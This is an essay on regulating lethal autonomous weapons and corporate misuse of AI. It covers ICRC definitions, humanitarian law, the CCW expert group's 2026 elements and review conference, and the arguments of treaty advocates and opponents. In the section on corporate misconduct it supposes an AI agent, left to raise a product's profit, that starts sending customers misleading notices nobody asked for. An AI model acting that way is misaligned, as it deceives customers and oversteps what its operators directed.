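# Policies to prevent lethal autonomous machines and corporate misuse of AI before superintelligence

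## Autonomous weapons, corporate misconduct and the means of controlling them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Corporate misconduct (or corporate malfeasance) is law-breaking or serious deception by a company or by people acting for it. Both are older than artificial intelligence (AI), with mines and price-fixing as early examples. AI changes both by having software do what a soldier or an employee used to do, which makes it harder to find the person who chose to cause the harm.

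The law on autonomous weapons is unfinished. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave government experts two years to write an international instrument, but that states did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

Autonomous weapons and corporate misuse of AI are already problems. Superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly every intellectual task, does not exist, and forecasts of its arrival differ widely. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) reported wide disagreement even about how likely AI is to surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and forecasters have not converged since.

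### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons by their autonomy in selecting targets and applying force to them. Autonomy in navigation does not count, so a remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks out a vehicle on a video feed, judges it a lawful target and fires, even if software holds the aircraft level and plans its route.

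Now suppose the pilot has marked a particular tank, jamming cuts the radio link seconds before impact, and image-tracking software steers the drone into the tank. Nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, but a person chose the target, and the ICRC also excludes "locking on" to a pre-defined target from its definition of autonomous weapons. States take a similar line in the Group of Governmental Experts, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in September 2026 that a weapon is autonomous if the attackers name only a category of target and the system determines which objects within it to strike, but not if they have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular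 formation.

That boundary can be easy to cross. If the tracking software loses the marked tank behind a treeline and fixes on a different one, the software has selected the target, but an observer on the ground would see no difference. In den Bosch added that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. By that test, a drone with a search mode probably falls inside the group's characterization even if its makers intended it mainly for piloted flight.

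The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a clear case of an autonomous weapon because it searches an area and picks its own targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works. A crew can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares what it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops emitting. Before launch, people have classified hostile radars as military targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, but they have not chosen the particular radar that the Harpy hits.

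The stored description is a "target profile", the set of conditions under which a system applies force. *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, treats such profiles as technically necessary for every weapon of this sort. The profiles also explain what is unusual about using one of these weapons. According to the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the person who activates the weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or exactly where or when.

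A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. A landmine has a crude target profile (enough weight on the plate), and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons now in use attack military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians or with barriers to keep them out, and that almost all are supervised by an operator who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The definition excludes decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a person to approve. A program that gives an officer a list of people to strike is therefore not an autonomous weapon, however little the officer checks the list.

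The expert group's wording, which differs slightly from the ICRC's, covers systems that can "identify, select and engage" a target. The group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would leave it out, because identification and selection both involve many stages, some of which people always perform. With three verbs in the test, someone could argue that a token human contribution to any one of them takes a weapon outside the definition. This seems right, and it is a reason to focus on who chose the specific target.

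### Humanitarian law and the review of new weapons

Humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Its most basic principle, distinction, requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the duty of precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that spare civilians where possible.

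A weapon that homes on radar emissions satisfies distinction when it strikes a radar on the roof of an apartment block, because the radar is a military object. But whether the strike is proportionate depends on who is in the building, which cannot be determined from the radar's emissions.

Sari breaks the duty to verify into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still confirm that a particular vehicle is a launcher and not a civilian van. A drone pilot can finish all four tasks before firing, but the crew of a Harpy cannot, because at launch they have no particular target to confirm.

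Lawyers disagree about what follows. The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful, so the user must be satisfied when activating the weapon that every strike it may make will be lawful. Sari replies that if people must make every legal determination before launch, but the last one is possible only after launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not draw.

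When the targets are military by nature and the area is empty of civilians, the gap between them is narrower than it looks, because a commander's advance judgement covers nearly anything the weapon could hit. Limits on target type, place and duration are meant to secure those conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons also relies on such limits, and Scharre (2023) notes that its revised text added a limit on area to the earlier limit on time. Where those conditions don't hold, Sari's objection is strong, but his own solutions have drawbacks. Handing control back to an operator slows the attack. Current systems can't judge proportionality well enough to be left to do it. Programming the weapon to break off whenever civilians or their property might be harmed makes it much less useful.

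Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) write in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, that states agree humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons but disagree about how it applies and whether it needs additions. They add that many of these disagreements are old disputes about interpretation that autonomous weapons have intensified.

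Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer looks at what the weapon does, how reliably it works, and the setting in which the army means to use it. The duty has gaps, since each state reviews its own weapons and the article does not require it to publish the result. Some states never joined the protocol. The United States is one of them, but it reviews weapons as a matter of its own policy. Turkey, which is also outside the protocol, told the expert group that any reviews must follow each state's own obligations. A software update can also change a weapon, so a review may go out of date even if the hardware stays the same.

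### Corporate misconduct and AI agents

AI can assist several familiar kinds of corporate misconduct, and can carry out some of them itself. In price-fixing, competitors agree to keep prices up, and a pricing program can enforce the agreement by matching a rival's cut within seconds, which removes the reward for cheating on the cartel. In fraud, a language model can write false invoices or customer reviews in large quantities. Software can also help a company conceal facts from regulators, courts or customers by sifting its files and burying the damaging ones. Unlawful surveillance of workers or customers used to take many hours of human watching, and now takes few. Unsafe release means selling a product that the company knows, or ought to know, is dangerous, and that product may be the AI itself.

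How far AI moves from assisting misconduct to carrying it out depends largely on AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) uses "agent" far more loosely, for anything that creates change, including chemical catalysts. A manager who has a chatbot write a false invoice is committing ordinary fraud with AI's help. If a manager instead tells an agent to raise the profit on a product line and leaves it running for a week, the agent might start sending customers misleading notices. Customers are deceived in both cases, but in the second, nobody wrote the lie or asked for it.

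Companies' use of AI may cause some harm without any misconduct. Suppose two competitors' pricing programs each learn, separately, that undercutting the other is unprofitable. Prices stay high, and customers lose as they would to a cartel. But competition law in the United States and the European Union targets agreements, and merely charging similar prices is not an agreement.

Companies could do wrong without any one person being guilty long before they used AI. Brundage and Bryson observe that an organization, through its parts, perceives its surroundings, processes the information and acts. The parts that perceive are often not the parts that act. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The seaman whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have made sure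 they were closed had gone to another post. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, although captains in the fleet had asked managers for one. Nobody intended the ship to sail with its doors open. The prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because English law then required proof against one person senior enough to represent the company, and the fault was spread between the ship and head office.

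### What joins the two problems

A military that buys the Harpy, or the SPICE-250, a bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael that can recognize types of target by camera, depends on the company's tests and its honesty about them. Falsifying a test result is corporate misconduct, and it may lead to a breach of humanitarian law when the weapon is used. Governments also protect their suppliers' secrets. Turkey stated in September 2026, in the same United Nations transcript, that no one should read the expert group's report as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without either, an official reviewing a foreign-made weapon has to trust much of what the company says about it.

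Both problems also spread responsibility over many people and machines. A single Harpy strike involves the engineers who compiled the signature library, the officer who drew the search area and the commander who gave the order. In den Bosch, quoted by ThePrint, said that some states want new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals but not on machines. The ICRC answers that a person always makes the decision to launch. This identifies someone, but it does not show that he or she could have foreseen the strike. The comparison with companies is limited, because an army has a chain of command with a named officer at each link, which many companies lack, and because a court can convict and fine a company as a legal person but cannot do so to an army.

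Finally, both problems may worsen as AI improves. The ICRC sees militaries investing in swarms, in AI for targeting and in weapons that attack a wider range of targets in more kinds of place, all of which erodes the limits that now keep most autonomous weapons away from civilians. In companies, a more capable agent can take on longer tasks with fewer checks. Brundage and Bryson noted in 2016 that people want intelligent systems because they act with some independence, and that this independence makes it impossible to foresee every dangerous thing they may do. But neither problem is certain to worsen. Russia argued at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. Regulators can also use AI to search company records, although companies can use it to hide them.

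### The policy tools

Governments have six main tools, and most of them fit both problems:

- Prohibition: a law or treaty forbids an act or a product outright, such as price-fixing or a weapon that hunts people.
- Licensing: nobody may build, sell or use the thing without a permit, which the licensing body can withdraw.
- Liability: those who cause harm pay for it or face punishment. Under vicarious liability a company answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.
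- Disclosure and audit: a company must report certain facts, and in a third-party audit an outside body examines it against a stated standard.
- Purchasing terms: a government buys only from suppliers that accept its conditions, or a supplier sells only to buyers that accept the supplier's.
- Limits on ownership and size: the state blocks a merger, breaks up a company or restricts who may own it.

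Russell and colleagues suggested judging policies by tests such as whether anyone can verify compliance, whether the rule is enforceable, how much risk it removes and whether governments would adopt it. Each policy meets some of these tests better than others. A ban on weapons that search for their own targets could remove a lot of risk, but an inspector may be unable to tell from the outside whether a drone has the forbidden software. Liability needs no advance inspection, but it applies after the harm and requires a court with power over the wrongdoer, which is easier to arrange for a company than for an army at war. Purchasing terms are quick to adopt, since a ministry can often write them into its next contract, but they don't affect a company that doesn't want to sell to the government.

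## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

The leading advocates of a treaty are the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups. Around 100 states support binding rules. The advocates accept that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, but object that each government decides alone what that law requires. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told the other CCW parties in September 2026 that the result could be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

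The case for a binding treaty rests mainly on five arguments. They don't all support the same rules, and the treaty that the ICRC proposes fits some of the arguments much better than others.

### Dignity

1. It is wrong to kill someone deliberately unless a person who understands what is at stake has decided on that killing.
2. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor readings match a target profile, so nobody has decided to kill the particular person it hits.
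3. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons against people, even enemy fighters whom soldiers may lawfully kill.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appealed to something like this when he said that letting such weapons kill would be "crossing a moral red line" (quoted in WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026).

Critics reject the first premise. A gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the people in it, and few think shelling is wrong for that reason. A soldier under attack has more reason to care about his chances of survival than about whether a person or a program selected him as a target. The usual reply is that somebody decided to attack the people in that trench at that moment, and could have held fire on seeing a white flag. This distinguishes shelling from an autonomous search, but the difference is small when the artillery is firing at a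 map square.

The ICRC faces a further difficulty because it would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks, which have crews. If the argument is sound, it should protect those crews too. But better technology does not weaken this argument, as it does most of the others. Someone who accepts it will want a permanent ban on weapons that target people, however accurate they become.

### Unpredictable effects

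1. Attackers can distinguish, weigh civilian harm and take precautions only if they can foresee roughly what their weapon will do.
2. What an autonomous weapon does depends on what its sensors meet after launch, and AI can make its behaviour harder still to predict or explain.
3. Therefore some autonomous weapons can't be used lawfully, and others can be used lawfully only within tight limits.

The ICRC's main example is a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and is therefore protected by humanitarian law. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser, told WGCU that current systems cannot recognize the contextual signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting, and that the risk of misidentification is very high.

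The best objection is that predictability is a matter of degree. Artillery shells go astray and frightened soldiers shoot the wrong people. If tests showed that a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, more people would die under a ban. Existing humanitarian law also forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a state that follows it would never field the worst autonomous weapons.

Advocates can answer that a low error rate in testing applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and that an enemy will work hard to create different ones with decoys and disguises. A flaw in a target profile also affects every weapon that carries it, whereas a soldier's misjudgement affects one engagement. On balance, I think this reply succeeds for weapons that target people in populated places. It is much weaker for weapons that attack ships or radars, because those targets look distinctive and seldom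 surrender.

### The accountability gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. When a sufficiently independent weapon kills wrongly, its programmers did not choose the target, its commander could not control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.
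3. Therefore nobody can fairly bear responsibility, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commander's control but not independent enough to deserve blame for what they do.

One answer is to blame the commander, who launched the weapon knowing it might go wrong. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposed that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow's reasoning suggests that blaming the officer would still be unfair, because agreeing to take the blame for an act does not give a person control over it. Criminal prosecution would also be difficult, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who used a tested weapon within its limits has probably committed no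 crime if it then struck a school bus.

Two things narrow the responsibility gap. States owe reparation for their forces' violations even if no individual is guilty. Sparrow was also writing about machines with far more independence than those now in service. With current weapons, the problem is more that many people each hold a small share of responsibility than that nobody is responsible.

A treaty could make it easier to prosecute commanders by limiting where and for how long they may let a weapon search for targets. Breaking the limit would itself be an offence, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended a particular death. This is a better argument for a treaty than the claim that autonomous weapons leave no one responsible.

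### Cheap mass killing

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made this argument most publicly. He worked with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short fictional film in which palm-sized drones find people by facial recognition and kill them with small explosive charges.

1. Rifles and piloted drones need a person for each weapon or nearly so, which means that killing thousands of people takes a large organization.
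2. Autonomous weapons do not, so a few people could launch as many as they could buy.
3. The parts are cheap and getting cheaper.
4. Therefore mass production of small anti-personnel weapons would let small groups kill on a scale that used to take an army.

A swarm of such weapons could also be programmed to kill only certain people, such as everyone who wears a red sweater, carries a poster or speaks a certain language, according to WGCU. Before the November conference, the UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organizations could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

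Terrorists don't sign treaties, and they can build crude autonomous weapons from hobby drones and free software. Russell's side can reply that a workshop might turn out dozens, but killing on the scale he fears takes factories, and arms manufacturers won't build those factories if no government may buy the product. This reply works better for purpose-built weapons than for ordinary military drones, which armies buy in great numbers for human pilots to fly. If a software update can turn one of these drones into a weapon that hunts people, a ban on production has to cover the software as well, and software is easy to copy and hide.

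### Unintended escalation

1. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides would react to each other faster than people can follow.
2. Neither side can test how they will interact, because each keeps its software secret.
3. Therefore a malfunction could start an exchange of fire, and perhaps a war, before any leader could stop it.

Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to one another as trading programs did on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but no one has a similar power to stop two hostile navies.

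Sceptics answer that leaders start wars, and that losing a machine is easier to overlook than losing a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The evidence against the sceptics is also thin. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) describes a wargame at RAND, an American research institute, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The result makes unintended escalation plausible, but one game among invented forces is weak evidence of how likely it is.

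### The two-tier approach

The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The most influential version, which the ICRC set out in May 2021, has two prohibitions in its first tier.

The first covers unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that kept learning in the field and changed its own target profile would probably be one. The position does not define "sufficiently", so states would have to settle that in negotiations or in their own weapon reviews.

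The second rule covers weapons designed or used to apply force against people. Because of the word "used", an army would break the rule if it took a weapon built to find vehicles and loaded it with a profile for human bodies. The rule does not protect a crew inside a vehicle, because the weapon's target is the vehicle.

Every other autonomous weapon falls into the second tier, where the ICRC proposes a combination of four kinds of limit:

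- **Targets.** Weapons might attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A school that soldiers have turned into a barracks is also a lawful target, but only because of how they are using it, and a sensor may be unable to tell.
- **Duration, area and scale.** A commander can judge a specific attack only if its bounds are narrow enough. A field that is empty at nine in the morning may have farm workers in it by noon.
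- **Situations.** Armies might use the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision.** A person must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and switch it off in time.

These rules would allow a Harpy to search an empty stretch of coast for an hour if its crew could still call it off, but not to circle a city all day. The supervision clause would take away a military advantage, since one reason armies want autonomy is that it lets a weapon keep working when its communications are jammed.

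The ICRC has since taken a firmer position on one point. In 2021 it gave "military by nature" as an example of a possible limit on targets. In the working paper it published before the expert group's last session, it recommends this limit as a treaty provision (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots asks for a treaty with much the same structure, which would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict other systems.

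The tiered structure addresses concerns about unpredictability and mass killing better than it addresses escalation. In a clash between two fleets of unmanned ships, the weapons would target military objects far from civilians, and the second tier would allow most of them as long as someone was supervising.

### From the 2013 campaign to the 2026 elements

The Stop Killer Robots campaign began in April 2013. Later that year, the CCW's parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The 2016 review conference then created the formal expert group.

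In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles drafted by the group. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability can't pass to a machine, and states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. The principles are not legally binding and don't prohibit any weapons.

In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president jointly called for a binding treaty by 2026. The CCW's parties responded that November by telling the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group would meet for ten days a year and report in 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) dismissed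 the mandate as a long-winded way of saying that the group would keep gathering ideas.

The campaign also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of a few states. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and another in December 2024. In its First Committee, where every member state votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does, 164 states voted yes in 2023 and 161 in 2024. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 yes votes in 2025, and the ICRC, quoted by Anews, reported 163 in October 2026.

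Those totals have hardly moved, but the resolutions' requests have become stronger. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The 2025 text called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", and the ICRC described the 2026 one as a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, however, and a government gives up very little by voting for one.

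A better measure is the number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. In September 2025 it was 42. WILPF, a women's peace organization, reports that the number passed 70 in a single week of March 2026, when a group of African states joined. By September it was 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Those 70 are more than half of the CCW's parties.

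The expert group adopted its elements by consensus on 4 September 2026. As its Dutch chair described them to the parties the following week, they contain:

- a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons;
- a statement that humanitarian law applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgment, to ensure that users comply with the law of armed conflict, and an account of how people exercise it;
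- measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The phrase "control and human judgment" was a compromise that replaced "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in an earlier draft. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Germany, Britain, Brazil and others supported the earlier wording, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia found the term subjective, and the United States argued that it was new and that humanitarian law did not require it.

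Negotiators cut a good deal from the text in the last week of talks. The group had worked on the principle that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has", as stated in its draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Any delegation could therefore reopen a passage at the end. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The final version doesn't mention ethics, the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability matters for accountability because investigators who can't reconstruct why a weapon fired will struggle to show who was at fault. France listed other gaps, including legal reviews of weapons after modification and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters.

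Delegations disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said they had, Cuba said they had not, and Brazil said the language on prohibitions had become weaker. The disagreement makes sense given the ICRC's account that the report keeps a structure of prohibitions and restrictions but mostly fills it with existing general rules of humanitarian law. The text contains neither of the ICRC's two bans. Turkey put on record that it understands "must" in the text to reflect only obligations that a state already has, which would mean that the elements add nothing to existing law.

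### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's seventh review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, according to the joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons.

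The proposal failed because the consensus rule lets a single opponent block it. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The Guardian, as relayed in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), reported that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks. The United States, which prefers non-binding rules, had proposed spending five years on guidelines. Turkey had said in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

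Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop". The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had objected even to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the word "elaborate". The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

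Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered-down. The new mandate is progress, because it concerns the instrument itself, while the previous one concerned elements of an instrument. But the campaigners have the stronger case on binding force, the question that matters most to them. The parties have postponed that decision, and the states that blocked it in November can block it again in 2028.

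France and Germany are more cautious in their official positions than WGCU suggested when it counted both among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), in which 39 parties said they were ready to move towards negotiating an instrument. That November, both also backed a joint working paper, which the United Nations (2025) published. In September 2026 France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that views differed and it would help to find a mandate that everyone could accept. Germany hoped for more work on "a meaningful instrument" and did not mention binding force. Neither country was among the seven sponsors in November. Both governments evidently want an instrument and are willing to negotiate one, but neither made binding force a condition in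 its September statement.

The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that national positions are more varied than the public debate, which can make the only choice seem to be whether to negotiate a treaty. Norway and Switzerland, for instance, want a binding instrument but would combine it with non-binding guidelines.

### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty who lose patience with consensus have three other routes.

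The first uses Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference, open to all states, to consider a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed this out before the expert group's final session, and Panama raised it in September. The 70 parties that are ready to negotiate would be enough, since a majority is 65. However, Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any protocol in the same manner as the convention itself. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that a new protocol also needs consensus.

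The General Assembly offers another route, because it can convene a treaty conference and adopt the resulting treaty by majority vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. A group of willing states could also negotiate a treaty among themselves, as some did over landmines in the 1990s.

Advocates see a gain in scope as well as speed from a separate treaty. It could govern a police force that used autonomous weapons on demonstrators, which a protocol to the CCW would not do because the CCW deals with armed conflict. Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2022) argued that a new process would let states draw on human rights law, criminal law and ethics, whereas some governments had insisted on discussing only humanitarian law in the CCW.

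Some states that favor binding rules also oppose leaving the CCW. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, cautioned against moving the subject elsewhere because that could deepen divisions. Singapore said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that an instrument would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons.

Singapore's point is the most serious objection to this route, but it also applies to a CCW protocol. Each party to the CCW chooses which protocols to accept, so Russia or the United States could allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it. Consensus gives the military powers a say over the wording without committing them to anything. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would probably have stricter terms, but fewer of the major military powers would join. Brazil told the other parties in September that the CCW was the best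 path to meaningful rules, but that the goal was too urgent to postpone indefinitely.

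## The case for existing law and national rules on autonomous weapons

Several leading makers of autonomous weapons are among the states that oppose a binding treaty. These states argue that humanitarian law already governs every weapon, and that machines may eventually comply with it better than frightened soldiers do. They also argue that some defences must react faster than a human can, and that a treaty would mainly restrain the states that keep their promises. They would leave the details to national rules, the best known of which is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

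### The argument against a new treaty

Humanitarian law restricts what attackers do, whatever weapon they use. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market violates the ban on indiscriminate attacks, just as he would by shelling it. Opponents of a treaty therefore see no gap in existing law. They add that definitions based on today's machines would soon be outdated, and that lawyers might treat anything missing from a list of prohibited weapons as permitted.

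Austria's complaint that each government decides alone what the law requires also applies to some of the treaty advocates' proposals. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, for instance, could leave governments to decide for themselves what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. But a rule against autonomous weapons that target people would leave them much less room for interpretation. States have added rules like that before. The CCW's parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, although humanitarian law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

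Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the most ambitious case for autonomous weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argued that a robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can hold fire until its sensors confirm that a person is armed, even if it is destroyed as a result. It also doesn't act out of panic or revenge. Arkin pointed to a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants with dignity and respect.

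His design puts an "ethical governor" between the weapon and the software that proposes attacks. The governor blocks every shot unless the mission's rules call for an attack on that target and no encoded prohibition applies. If it permits a shot, it then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians nearby.

The governor's weakness is that it depends on accurate information from the sensors. It can't enforce a ban on shooting people who surrender if the sensors mistake a man raising his hands for a man raising a rifle. Soldiers also sometimes refuse unlawful orders. Arkin thought that robots could refuse them too, but an army that wants to commit a massacre could change its robots' software so that they obey.

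Arkin favoured a moratorium until machines could meet the standard, and he had narrow missions in mind. His argument counts against a permanent ban on weapons that target people, but not against rules that keep those weapons out of service until someone shows that they outperform soldiers, which no public test has yet done.

The argument from speed is stronger. A ship's radar may first detect a sea-skimming missile about 25 kilometres away, when it comes over the horizon. The missile arrives in about 80 seconds at just under the speed of sound, and in about 25 seconds at three times the speed of sound. An operator might approve one interception in that time, but not thirty. However, few treaty advocates dispute this, and the ICRC's second tier would allow supervised weapons that shoot down missiles. The argument works against a ban on all autonomous weapons, which most advocates do not seek.

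Cheating is a harder problem for supporters of a treaty, because a government could wait until the first day of a war to load the forbidden software onto its piloted drones. How much an honest state would lose depends on what the treaty prohibits. Giving up weapons that hunt people would hardly weaken a navy, but it could greatly weaken an army that was short of infantry and facing an enemy in trenches.

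### How the military powers differ

The United States set out its position in a working paper on 4 November 2026, twelve days before the review conference. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter relaying Newsweek's account of the paper, reports that the United States proposed five more years of work by the expert group towards a non-binding instrument. (The conference allowed two years and left open whether the result would be binding.) The United States argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would put the states that ratify it under a different legal regime from those that don't. It also claimed that autonomous functions, used appropriately, can reduce the risk to civilians.

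The first of these arguments is hard to reconcile with a request for five years. The second applies to every treaty that some states decline to join, and a non-binding text would also leave states following different rules. Banner and Backbone found no testing data for the third argument in the coverage of the paper. The claim is plausible for a missile that steers away from a bus, but much less so for a weapon that has to recognize a surrendering soldier.

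Russia goes further, rejecting both a treaty and a moratorium and holding that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. According to the same newsletter, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia dragged out the talks in Geneva while the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept.

Israel makes the Harpy and relies heavily on automated missile defence, so it has a direct interest in how autonomous weapons are regulated. It argues that people exercise judgment at many stages, from a weapon's design to the order to launch it, and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. It resists any wording that would go beyond existing law.

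India objects mainly to the timing of a binding instrument, which it calls premature. It wants discussion to stay in the CCW and warns against stigmatizing a technology with many civilian uses. In 2023 it was one of a handful of states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

China says it supports a ban. Its 2022 working paper for the expert group would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, hardly any army would want what it prohibits, and China could accept it without giving anything up. The Harpy would not be covered, because it attacks only emissions that match its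 library.

Several American allies are also reluctant. According to the newsletter's account of the Guardian's reporting, Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks national security policy, quoted the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon at the time, and it is close to the ICRC's. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, but Garamone (2023) stated in the official news item *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the core was unchanged.

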